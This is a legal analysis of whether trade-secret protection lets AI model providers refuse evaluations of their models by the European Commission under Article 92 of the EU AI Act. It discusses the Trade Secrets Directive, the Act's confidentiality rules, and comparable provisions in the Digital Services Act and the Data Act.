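# Whether trade secrets can justify refusing an EU evaluation of a general-purpose AI model

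## The Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models that companies sell or give away in the European Union, and to demand access to them for that purpose. The power comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Access can go well beyond what a paying customer gets, and can include source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for evaluations, it can also include the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Companies guard much of this material as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Article 92 does not mention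 trade secrets, which leaves open whether a company may lawfully refuse an evaluation because of them.

### Models, providers and the AI Office

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, such as a large language model, and a system is the product that someone builds around it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes this definition.

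The provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever the provider is based, so an American or Chinese developer that supplies its model in the EU is also a provider.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, lists providers' main duties: to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act uses that term for large-scale risk from the most capable models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights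 or society as a whole. A model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" behind such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its provider must then also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against intruders.

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. This is an exception to the Act's wider system. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes that system as a hybrid model in which member states and the Commission share enforcement. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and a reference to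 one is a reference to the other. Article 92 therefore means the same body when it says that "the AI Office" conducts the evaluation and "the Commission" requests the access.

*Recital 162*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the official reason for centralising enforcement, which is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, offers the more practical reason that a single enforcer avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the EU's data protection law, which 27 national systems enforce. The European Parliament and Council kept the arrangement when they amended the Act in July 2026. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the Commission's exclusive competence over models and widens the AI Office's role to cover more of the AI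 systems that a model's provider, or a company in the same group, builds on that model.

Under Article 88(2), a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. Companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office about its provider. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, may send the office a formal warning, which the Act calls a qualified alert. None of them can order a provider to give access to its model under Article 92, so the Commission is the one authority that a company worried about its secrets has to deal with, and the one whose handling of the material matters most.

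### From documents to the model itself

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the articles on supervision and fines took effect only a year later. Euronews reported the change that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

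The Commission's least intrusive formal power is to request information from a provider under *Article 91* (European Commission edition). It may ask for the documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, or for any further information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

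The AI Office used this power quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the supervision up to then "very cooperative". The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly confusing because a company need not answer a "simple request" under the Act's new rules on AI systems. Article 91 has no such category, and a provider that ignores a request under it risks a fine.

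Before it requests access to a model, the AI Office may open what Article 92(7) calls a structured dialogue, to gather information about the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. The AI Office does not have to open one. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission page, describes the office's existing technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient, but this is a statement of practice and does not give providers a right to be consulted first. If a structured dialogue does take place, it gives the provider an early chance to explain which material is sensitive and to propose a less revealing way of testing the same thing.

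Then there is the evaluation itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows one on either of two grounds, after the AI Office has consulted the Board, a body of member-state representatives:

- **Compliance.** The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider is meeting its obligations, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
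- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office may evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate such risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

Only the compliance ground depends on a failed attempt to get the answer from documents. This is easy to miss, because summaries tend to present the powers as a ladder. Christoph describes them as "designed to escalate in sequence" and treats the panel's alert as the trigger for a systemic-risk evaluation. The wording is looser on both points. An alert is the leading example of a reason to investigate systemic risk, not a condition for doing so, and nothing in that ground obliges the AI Office to send an Article 91 request beforehand. The provider of a frontier model therefore cannot defeat a systemic-risk evaluation simply by pointing out that the Commission never asked for the paperwork. (It might still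 argue that paperwork would have been enough, which is an argument about proportionality.)

Article 92 sets no test for when information is "insufficient" to assess compliance. A provider that leaves sensitive information out of its Article 91 response may therefore give the Commission grounds for an evaluation.

For either purpose the Commission may request access to the model through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may do the work with its own staff or appoint independent experts, outside persons or bodies who evaluate the model on its behalf. The request must contain:

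- its legal basis;
- its purpose and the reasons for it;
- the period within which the provider must give access;
- the fines for failing to do so.

An Article 91 request must state its purpose but not its reasons, so the standard for an access request is slightly higher. Without reasons, a provider that wants to object would have nothing to measure the demand against. Under the Implementing Regulation, a decision requesting access (an "access decision") must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, as well as the time limit. The Commission gives legal certainty and proportionality as its reasons for this requirement. A provider should therefore know exactly which components the Commission wants, and can say whether each one is secret.

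The provider's duty is clear, though the drafting is untidy. Article 92(5) obliges the provider to supply "the information requested", but obliges the people who legally represent a company to provide "the access requested". An argument based on this mismatch would probably fail, because Article 101 separately makes failure to give access a ground for a fine.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the request to reduce a systemic risk requires a prior evaluation, which must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can therefore still make the other requests if a provider blocks an evaluation.

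### What an evaluator can see

How much a company could lose varies a good deal with what it must give access to, the main cases being APIs, source code and weights.

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. An evaluator with API access can run thousands of tests, for instance to check whether the model gives usable help with a cyberattack, but cannot see how the model produced its answers. Companies already sell this kind of access, so they have less to keep secret here than with any other kind. They may still worry about providing a version without the usual safety filters, or about releasing enough outputs for a rival to train an imitation.

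Source code is the text of the programs used to train a model, run it and filter its inputs and outputs. An evaluator can use it to check whether a safeguard works as the provider described and to see what the training process rewarded. It can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and methods that a competitor could copy without repeating the years of expensive experiments it took to find them.

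Training produces a model's weights, which are billions of numbers or more that mean nothing when read one at a time. With access to them, an evaluator can run the model without the provider's outer filters, measure what happens inside it as it produces an answer, and retrain it slightly to find out how easily its safety training can be removed. Companies guard weights closely because anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable hardware and code. A thief saves the cost of training and can remove the safeguards, and the company has no reliable way to get the copy back. An evaluator can in principle work with the weights on the provider's own machines without receiving a copy, so the conditions of access are almost as important as what is accessed.

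### The argument for refusal

It is natural to think that a company need not hand its most valuable secrets to anyone. But "this is confidential" is some distance from "the Commission may not see it". Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The material that the Commission has requested is a trade secret.
2. EU law forbids others to obtain a trade secret without its holder's consent.
3. That prohibition binds the Commission when it acts under Article 92.

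Therefore the provider may refuse.

The conclusion holds if and only if all three premises are true. Whether something is a trade secret depends on the particular material. A model's weights may well qualify, while an interface that the public already uses may well not. The obvious source for the supposed ban on obtaining secrets without consent is the Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, which protects trade secrets against unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure. The word "unlawful" suggests that some ways of acquiring a secret are lawful even if its holder objects.

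The provider's weakest claim is that the prohibition binds the Commission. A rule that stops a competitor from taking a secret does not obviously stop a public authority from inspecting it. The provider would also have to explain why the prohibition prevails over Article 92(5), which obliges providers to give access and contains no exception for secrets.

A provider that loses this argument still has others. They do not require a trade secret to be beyond the Commission's reach in principle, and they are about the particular request:

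- **The request asks for more than the evaluation needs.** This is an appeal to proportionality, the EU law test that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed, and not impose a burden out of proportion to that aim. A provider might say, for example, that tests through an API would answer the Commission's question without anyone touching the weights.
- **The Commission cannot keep the material safe.** EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, and the Act has a confidentiality article of its own, Article 78. A duty not to disclose is not the same as a secure computer, though, and the provider may doubt the security of the Commission or of its independent experts.
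- **The request falls outside the Act.** The model may not be on the EU market, for instance, or neither ground for an evaluation may be present.

These objections would have different results. The natural response to an excessive request is a narrower one, and poor security is most naturally a reason to insist on better conditions, such as testing on the provider's premises. Only a request outside the Act would fail altogether, and it would fail even if the material were not secret.

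## What EU trade-secret law protects, and against whom

A provider that refuses an evaluation on grounds of secrecy first has to show that the material is a trade secret. The test is in Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive. Information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it.
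2. It "has commercial value because it is secret".
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

A combination of components can be secret even if every part of it is public, because secrecy can lie in their "precise configuration and assembly". Under Recital 14, the commercial value of the information may be merely potential, and one sign of it is that misuse would probably harm the holder's technical potential, finances or ability to compete. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights or duties.) The *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* (2024) from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that the definition repeats the wording of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.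 It should therefore be familiar to a provider from outside the EU.

Calling the whole model a trade secret is not enough. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) cites a survey of 2023 litigation, published by the EU's intellectual property office, in which national courts routinely rejected claims as vague as "all company information". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar line in *Antea Polska* (2022, reproduced in English by the law firm Afik Law). A losing bidder for a Polish public contract wanted to see its rivals' bids, but the authority had withheld parts of them as trade secrets. The Court held that an authority is not bound by a company's "mere claim" that information is confidential and must require the company to demonstrate it. The case concerned disclosure to another company, not to a regulator, but it would be odd if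 a bare claim counted for more against a regulator. A provider therefore has to make its case separately for each component of the model.

### Which parts of a model qualify

Weights that a provider keeps on its own servers qualify most easily as trade secrets. Outsiders cannot download them, a rival that obtained them would save the cost of training, and a company that limits access to a few employees and logs every copy can readily show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. The French law firm Dreyfus judges in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) that weights "frequently satisfy" the French version of the test. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practice guide for lawyers, copyright in weights is uncertain because it depends on whether they reflect human creative choices, so their main protection may be trade secrets and contracts.

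Closed weights should meet Article 2(1)'s definition of a trade secret, unless the provider has failed to take reasonable steps to keep them secret. Margoni and King cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin for the view that trade-secret law presupposes information that is structured, identifiable and generated by humans. That view could exclude weights, because a training algorithm sets them. But a file of weights is easily identifiable, and Article 2(1) does not require a human author. Its third condition refers to whoever lawfully controls the information, not to who or what produced it.

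Unpublished source code usually qualifies as a trade secret too, though seldom all of it. Training programs typically rely on open-source libraries that anyone can read, so the secret is the code the company wrote itself and perhaps how it combined that code with the libraries. The code must also be valuable because it is secret. Maienza (2025), in *Trade Secrets In The AI Era*, observes that the competitive edge of an AI system often lies more in how its developer trained it than in its source code. On that view, code that implements a new training method is a strong candidate for protection, while a routine script for loading files is a weak one, even if nobody outside the company has seen it.

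It is unclear whether a system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation, qualifies as a trade secret. Maienza includes prompts and instructions among the assets "ideally suited" to trade-secret protection, but every user interacts with them. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* identifies prompt injection, in which crafted input makes a model depart from its instructions, as a threat that may expose AI trade secrets. If a user can extract the prompt with a single sentence, it looks "readily accessible" and therefore not secret. If extraction takes a specialist several weeks, the prompt may still be secret, though publishing it would end that. The prompt's value is also uncertain. Long instructions that the provider has refined over thousands of tests could be worth copying, but a request to be polite and concise is not.

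How a provider built its training data raises a different problem, because much of the raw material is public. Margoni and King argue that large collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, rarely qualify as trade secrets. They are more open to protecting the "recipe", the rules and algorithms a developer uses to choose its sources. They reason that knowing which datasets a company used would not normally reveal the recipe, since many ways of filtering and weighting could give similar results. They also accept that specialised private collections, such as annotated medical images or logs of user interactions, may be trade secrets. Their argument about public data perhaps understates the first condition, under which an unusual combination of public sources can be secret. That matters little here, because the combination is a large part of what a provider would call its recipe,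 and a specific, unpublished recipe should qualify.

Unpublished safety test results may well be secret and carefully guarded, but it is less clear that their secrecy gives them commercial value. If a provider's tests showed its model helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis in 12% of attempts, a competitor would learn little from that figure. It might learn a good deal from the test questions, the methods that got past the safeguards, or a record of which fixes failed. Maienza's list of assets suitable for trade-secret protection includes evaluation frameworks, but these are not the same as results.

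WIPO's *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* for Germany explains that the German definition also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy, which the Directive mentions only in recital 14. Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) has held that a company has such an interest where disclosure could give competitors exclusive technical or commercial knowledge. By that standard, a test method could qualify more easily than an embarrassing score. The provider might argue that it would lose customers if a score leaked, and recital 14 does count harm to business and financial interests. There is good reason to doubt so wide a reading, because it would make almost any bad news about a product a trade secret.

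Weights that the provider has released for anyone to download do not meet the first condition. A licence restricting their use does not change this, because the definition depends on access rather than permission to use. Other material behind the same model may still be a trade secret, including the training code, the data recipe and any unreleased version from before safety training. Weights shared only with a few testers under a confidentiality agreement may also still meet the condition, since sharing them this way need not make them generally known.

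So the first premise of the argument for refusal is often true of the material that providers most want to protect, and a provider of closed weights can reasonably expect to establish that premise.

### What the holder can forbid

The argument also needs the second premise, that EU law forbids others from obtaining a trade secret without its holder's consent. This premise is false when stated so generally.

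Unlike a patent holder, the holder of a trade secret cannot stop others from using the same information if they discovered it independently. Under recital 16, the Directive should not create "any exclusive right" to the information it protects. Article 3(1) lists several lawful ways to acquire a secret without the holder's permission, including independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is on the market. A rival that finds the same training method through its own experiments has therefore acquired it lawfully. So has a researcher who works out how a public chatbot filters its answers by testing it, unless a valid contract forbids this. WIPO says the holder can seek remedies against unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure, but cannot prevent lawful use.

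Under Article 4, acquiring a secret without consent is unlawful if it involves "unauthorised access to, appropriation of, or copying of" the holder's files or other materials, or any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. Using or disclosing a secret without consent is unlawful for someone who acquired it unlawfully, or who breaks a duty to keep it confidential or to limit its use. Lack of consent is necessary but not sufficient in all these cases.

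Recital 4 describes theft, unauthorised copying, economic espionage and breaches of confidentiality, which have little in common with an official inspection. Still, a provider could argue that if the Commission copies its files against its will, the copying is "unauthorised", whatever the Commission's motives. That would be a reasonable argument if the Directive had no rules about public authorities.

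### When a public authority asks

The Directive weighs against letting companies keep information from regulators, though others have read it as allowing this. When the European Parliament approved it in April 2016, the European Public Health Alliance, a campaign group, warned in *European Parliament's vote turns health into a trade secret* (2016) that companies would be able to keep information on the safety of medicines from "patients, regulators and the public".

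Under Article 1(2)(b), the Directive "shall not affect" EU or national rules that oblige companies, "for reasons of public interest", to disclose information that administrative or judicial authorities need for their work. This information expressly includes trade secrets. Article 92 of the AI Act fits the description closely, because it obliges providers to give the Commission access for its supervision of models. Recital 11 of the Directive also preserves rules that "allow public authorities to collect information" for their work, so a provider has little room to argue that letting an official test a model, or examine weights on the provider's own machine, is not disclosure.

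Article 1(2)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive leaves powers under other laws unchanged, so a provider cannot use the Directive to limit the Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 1(2)(b) does not itself give the Commission any power.

Article 3(2) goes further and treats the acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret as lawful "to the extent that" it is "required or allowed by Union or national law". An evaluation involves all three acts, because the provider discloses the secret, the Commission acquires it, and its evaluators use it to run their tests. The Commission has a power to evaluate, not a duty, so it relies on the word "allowed" and the AI Act's permission to obtain the material. The provider can rely on "required", because a decision imposes a duty on it.

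Recital 18 restates the rule for anything "imposed or permitted by law" and gives statutory audits as an example. No one supposes that a company may refuse its auditor access to unpublished accounts, prices and contracts because they are confidential, but the auditor must keep them confidential afterwards. Under recital 18, public authorities likewise remain bound by their duties of confidentiality after lawfully acquiring a trade secret, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the Polish procurement case.

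That qualification matters because Article 1(2)(c) leaves intact any EU or national rules that require or allow authorities to disclose information that businesses have submitted to them. These include the EU's rules on public access to documents, which Recital 11 mentions. The Directive therefore does not itself guarantee that the Commission will keep a trade secret confidential. A provider has to look for that guarantee in the confidentiality rules that bind the Commission.

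The Commission would rely mainly on Article 3(2), but Article 5(d) gives it a second defence. National courts must dismiss a claim for trade-secret remedies if the defendant acted "for the purpose of protecting a legitimate interest" that EU or national law recognises. Protecting public safety against systemic risk seems to qualify. But Article 5(d) is only a defence to a lawsuit and doesn't require anyone to hand over information, so it would be unwise to base a power of inspection on it.

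The argument against refusal is then short:

1. The Directive treats the acquisition of a trade secret as lawful to the extent that EU law requires or allows it.
2. A valid access decision under Article 92 requires the provider to give access and allows the Commission to obtain it.
3. Therefore, when a provider gives the access that such a decision requires, no one violates the trade secret.

The argument does not depend on the secret's value or the holder's consent, so it applies to weights that cost a billion euros to train just as it does to a customer list. Margoni and King likewise read Articles 1(2)(b), 3(2) and 5 of the Directive as making trade secrecy a "conditional entitlement". Their article supports this reading, but it does not settle how far Article 92 of the AI Act extends, because it is mainly about the documentation and public summaries that providers must produce under Article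 53.

National laws do not seem to offer a way around this. Article L. 151-7 of the French Commercial Code, for example, bars a company from relying on secrecy where EU law requires or authorises someone to obtain the secret. The translation in French Business Law's *Article L151-7 of the French Commercial code* specifically mentions authorities' "powers of investigation, control, authorisation or sanction". *Amendement N° CL75* (Gauvain, 2018) added these words in the National Assembly. Its explanatory note acknowledged that the bill already followed Article 3(2), but the Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on draft laws, wanted more explicit wording. The amendment therefore seems to clarify the EU rule rather than add to it, though one country's reading does not bind the EU courts. The German statute has a similar but shorter provision, which permits the acquisition, use or disclosure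 of a trade secret where the law allows it.

Member states can generally protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive does, because it is a minimum harmonisation measure. In a working paper on EU trade-secret law, Dubey (2026) blames this approach for significant gaps in legal certainty for cross-border business. However, Article 1(1) lets member states go further only if they comply with certain provisions of the Directive, including Articles 3 and 5. It would therefore not permit a national law that made it unlawful for the Commission to acquire a secret under a valid access decision. Such a law would also conflict with the AI Act, which as an EU regulation applies directly and takes precedence over national law.

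Providers also have rights to property and to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These rights affect how much access the Commission may demand, but not whether the Directive prohibits it from demanding access at all.

### Access that the law does not require

However, Article 3(2) protects an acquisition only "to the extent that" the law requires or allows it. If the Commission has no ground for an evaluation, or asks for more than the evaluation needs, the AI Act may not authorise the demand, in which case Article 3(2) would not protect the acquisition.

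The words "to the extent that" mean that a demand can be partly covered. An access decision that validly requires the source code of a model's safety filter does not make it lawful for an evaluator to copy the model's training code from the same server. It also does not allow an outside expert to use what they have learned about the filter in their own product. The expert would be breaching a duty to limit the use of the secret, which Article 4(3) makes unlawful even though the original access was lawful.

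But the objection does not show that trade secrets justify refusal. A provider that thinks an access decision goes too far must rely on the limits in Article 92, on proportionality or on another rule of EU law, because the Trade Secrets Directive contains no standard for deciding how much of a model the Commission needs to see. Secrecy may make an excessive demand more harmful, and so strengthen a complaint about proportionality, but the demand must be excessive on other grounds before Article 3(2) ceases to cover it. EU courts also presume that a Commission decision is lawful until they annul it or the Commission withdraws it, so the provider's own view that a decision is invalid does not remove its duty to comply.

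### Secrets promised to a business partner

A provider may have a more awkward problem if it has promised someone else to keep the material secret. Suppose it licensed medical records from a hospital group under a contract that forbids disclosure to "any third party", and the Commission demands access to the code and files that show how it used the records. Article 4(3)(b) of the Directive makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement, so the provider may seem to have to break either the contract or the AI Act.

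There is little real conflict. Article 3(2) covers "disclosure" as well as acquisition and makes no exception for secrets held under contract. If a valid access decision requires the provider to disclose the secret, the disclosure is lawful under the Directive, so the hospital group has no trade-secret claim against the provider.

The provider might still sue for breach of contract, since recital 39 leaves contract law unaffected. The outcome would depend on the contract and the national law that governs it. Many confidentiality agreements have an express exception for disclosures that the law requires, which would defeat the claim. Where there is none, a court may well read one into the agreement. In Germany, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), courts must take the trade-secrets statute into account when they interpret contracts, so contractual secrecy generally has the same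 scope as the statute. The same guide describes contracts as generally taking precedence over the statute. This helps the provider little, because the precedence concerns what the parties owe each other under trade-secret law and does not let them change what one of them owes a public authority.

In any case, a claim by the partner would not give the provider a right to refuse the Commission. The Commission is not a party to the agreement, and two companies cannot contract one of them out of a duty under an EU regulation. If they could, any provider could defeat Article 92 by signing a confidentiality agreement with its own subsidiary. At worst, a provider with a badly drafted contract complies with the decision and owes its partner damages. (A partner that holds the secret itself, or a contract under foreign law, raises further difficulties.)

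The contract can still control how the provider complies. It may oblige the provider to warn the partner, mark the material as confidential, ask for access to take place on its own premises, and hand over no more than the decision requires. Confidentiality agreements typically make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but are less likely to make one for disclosures that it merely allows. A provider that volunteers a partner's secrets in an informal dialogue with the AI Office is therefore more exposed to a claim than one that waits for a formal access decision.

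## Whether the AI Act contains a secrecy exception to model access

The Trade Secrets Directive allows other EU laws to give authorities access to trade secrets, so a provider can refuse an evaluation on grounds of secrecy only if the AI Act contains an exception. Article 92, which creates the power to evaluate models, contains none. The best candidate elsewhere in the Act is Article 78, which covers confidentiality and mentions trade secrets and source code.

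### Whom Article 78 binds

Article 78(1) requires those applying the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of information "obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities", to protect trade secrets among other things. This duty binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that check whether certain products conform to EU law) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation".

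The confidentiality duty in Article 78(1) therefore falls on the people who apply the Act, and it covers information they have already obtained. If a provider refuses to hand over its source code, the Commission has no code to keep confidential. A provider that cited Article 78(1) to justify the refusal would be using a rule about how the Commission must treat the code to stop the Commission from getting it.

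A provider cannot justify refusing access by arguing that it is also a "person involved in the application" of the Act and must therefore protect secrets, including its own. A company trains its own weights and does not obtain them in carrying out a task under the Act. It also does not breach its own confidence by showing a secret to an official who has to keep it. The phrase still has a purpose if it excludes providers, because it covers the outside experts and contractors who work for the authorities.

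Under Article 78(1), the duty to protect trade secrets does not apply in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism, whistleblowing and the protection of a recognised legitimate interest. This exception does not help providers, because it reduces the protection a secret gets once the Commission has it.

The provider's best textual argument comes from *Recital 167*, in the European Commission's edition. Under one sentence, everyone who applies the Act should respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. Under another, they should carry out their tasks "in such a manner as to protect" trade secrets, and that sentence is not limited to information they already hold. A provider could argue that the Commission fails to protect a secret if it evaluates the model in a needlessly revealing way, for instance by copying the weights when it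 could have tested them on the provider's machines.

That is a sensible argument about method, but it falls short of a right to refuse, because the Commission has to carry out its tasks in some manner. The list of interests to protect also includes the effective implementation of the Act, which Article 78(1)(b) links in particular to "inspections, investigations or audits". (This may mean only that officials should not leak their plans for an inspection. Still, it would be strange if the same paragraph let companies block one.)

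Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary", and this limit applies whether or not the data is secret.

### Provisions that expect providers to hand over secrets

Other parts of the Act make sense only if providers give secrets to the authorities. Articles 53(7) and 55(3), which end the two main articles on model providers' duties, require authorities to treat whatever they obtain under those articles, "including trade secrets", in accordance with Article 78. If providers could withhold their trade secrets, these words would apply only to secrets they volunteered.

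Neither rule mentions Article 92, which gives a provider a weak argument that the legislators expected secrets to be in documents but not in the model itself. But Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers, including the power to evaluate, so what the Commission learns in an evaluation may well count as information obtained under Article 53.

Article 92(3), in the European Commission's edition, names source code as something the Commission may request. Article 78(1)(a) uses the same words, "including source code", to describe the secrets that authorities must protect. The legislators therefore chose source code as an example both of what the Commission may request and of what it must then keep confidential. If trade secrets were exempt, the Commission could demand little except code that was already public.

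Article 92(3) does not mention model weights, but the European Commission's Implementing Regulation does, along with "internal access" and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The regulation makes no exception for trade secrets. This alone proves little about the Act, because an implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot remove an exception the law contains. It does show how the Commission understands its power, and the committee of member-state representatives that must vet such rules gave a favourable opinion on the regulation.

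The AI Act also sets out, in Article 75(3), what happens when a provider withholds information. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, despite making all appropriate efforts, it may turn to the AI Office, and access "shall be enforced". The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, and the national authority must keep it confidential under Article 78. The procedure contains no exception for information withheld as a trade secret.

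### Where EU law does limit disclosure

The legislators knew how to write a reservation for secrecy. They did so several times in the AI Act and in other recent laws on digital business:

| Provision | Who would receive the information | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(5) | A company that takes over responsibility for a high-risk system, for instance by putting its own name on it | The original provider must help the new one, subject to the protection of trade secrets |
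| AI Act, Article 52(6) | The public, through a list of models with systemic risk | The Commission must publish the list, subject to the protection of trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | The provider must inform them, subject to the protection of trade secrets |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(5) | Independent researchers whom a regulator has vetted | The platform may ask the regulator to amend the request |
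| Data Act, Article 4(8) | Users of connected products, such as cars and farm machines | The company that holds the data may refuse in exceptional cases |

None of these recipients is an authority that supervises the company. Where the same laws deal with supervisors, the reservation is absent or much weaker. The clearest example is Article 53(1) of the AI Act. Point (a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, with no reservation for secrets. Point (b), directly below it, requires the same provider to inform companies that build on its model and does include a reservation, so its absence from point (a) is unlikely to be an oversight.

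The reservation in point (b) creates a problem for companies that build on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports work with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a checklist for recruitment software that relies on such a model. It describes how gaps in what the model's provider shares may leave the software's provider without the evidence it needs to show that it complies with the Act. The legislators seem to have accepted this problem to some extent between companies. But if a national authority investigates the recruitment software, Article 75(3) gives it a way to get the missing information through the AI Office.

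Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes a similar distinction. Under paragraphs 1 and 3, the largest platforms must give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and must explain how their algorithms work. Paragraph 2 requires regulators to take due account of the platform's interest in protecting its trade secrets, but does not let the platform withhold anything. A platform can object on grounds of secrecy only when the data would go to a researcher. Paragraph 5 then lets it ask for the request to be changed if access would create a significant vulnerability in the protection of its secrets, but it must suggest another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides.

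The Data Act, which gives people rights over data from the connected products they use, comes closest to the exception that a model provider would want. As adopted in 2023, Article 4(8) allows a company to refuse a user's request if it can demonstrate that disclosing its trade secrets is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the user's safeguards. The company must give the user its reasons in writing and notify a national authority. By contrast, Article 19(3) requires a company to disclose trade secrets to a public body that requests data because of an exceptional need, but only as far as is strictly necessary and after the body has taken measures to protect them. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Data Act about six months before the AI Act, so they could have copied Article 4(8) if they had wanted model providers to be able to refuse the Commission.

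Lawmakers drew the same distinction in the July 2026 amendments, under which secrecy limits what the AI Office must show the parties but not what it may collect. Under the new Article 75d(2), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, a company facing a decision about its AI system may see the AI Office's file, subject to the company's or others' interest in protecting business secrets.

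### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

One provision does restrict which secrets an authority may see. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, gives national authorities access to the source code of a high-risk AI system "upon a reasoned request", but only if:

- access is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements; and
- the authority has exhausted the tests and audits it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

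Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou's commentary on the article, *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (2025), notes that both conditions must hold. Article 92(3) contains neither condition.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, built on its own language model. An authority must try other checks before it may read the program's source code. The AI Office can request the model's source code without trying other checks first, at least if it is investigating systemic risk. Since July 2026 the AI Office may hold both powers over the same company, because Article 75a(3) lets it use the source-code power in Article 74(13) for the systems it now supervises. The company therefore has good reason to argue about where the system ends and the model begins. For example, code that filters the model's answers before the user sees them could plausibly belong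 to either.

The legislators probably left these conditions out of Article 92(3) on purpose. They negotiated both articles as part of the same law, and when they gave the AI Office the conditional power over systems in 2026, they left its power over models unchanged. The difference also has a plausible explanation, since one central office handles model providers' secrets, while authorities in every member state may ask for the source code of a high-risk system.

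There are reasons for doubt, though. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the negotiators had to add one, and Article 92 shows signs of haste, such as its inconsistent wording on "information" and "access". No recital explains why source code should be easier to obtain for a model than for a high-risk system. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This condition is similar to the second one in Article 74(13), but it applies to the whole evaluation rather than to source code in particular.

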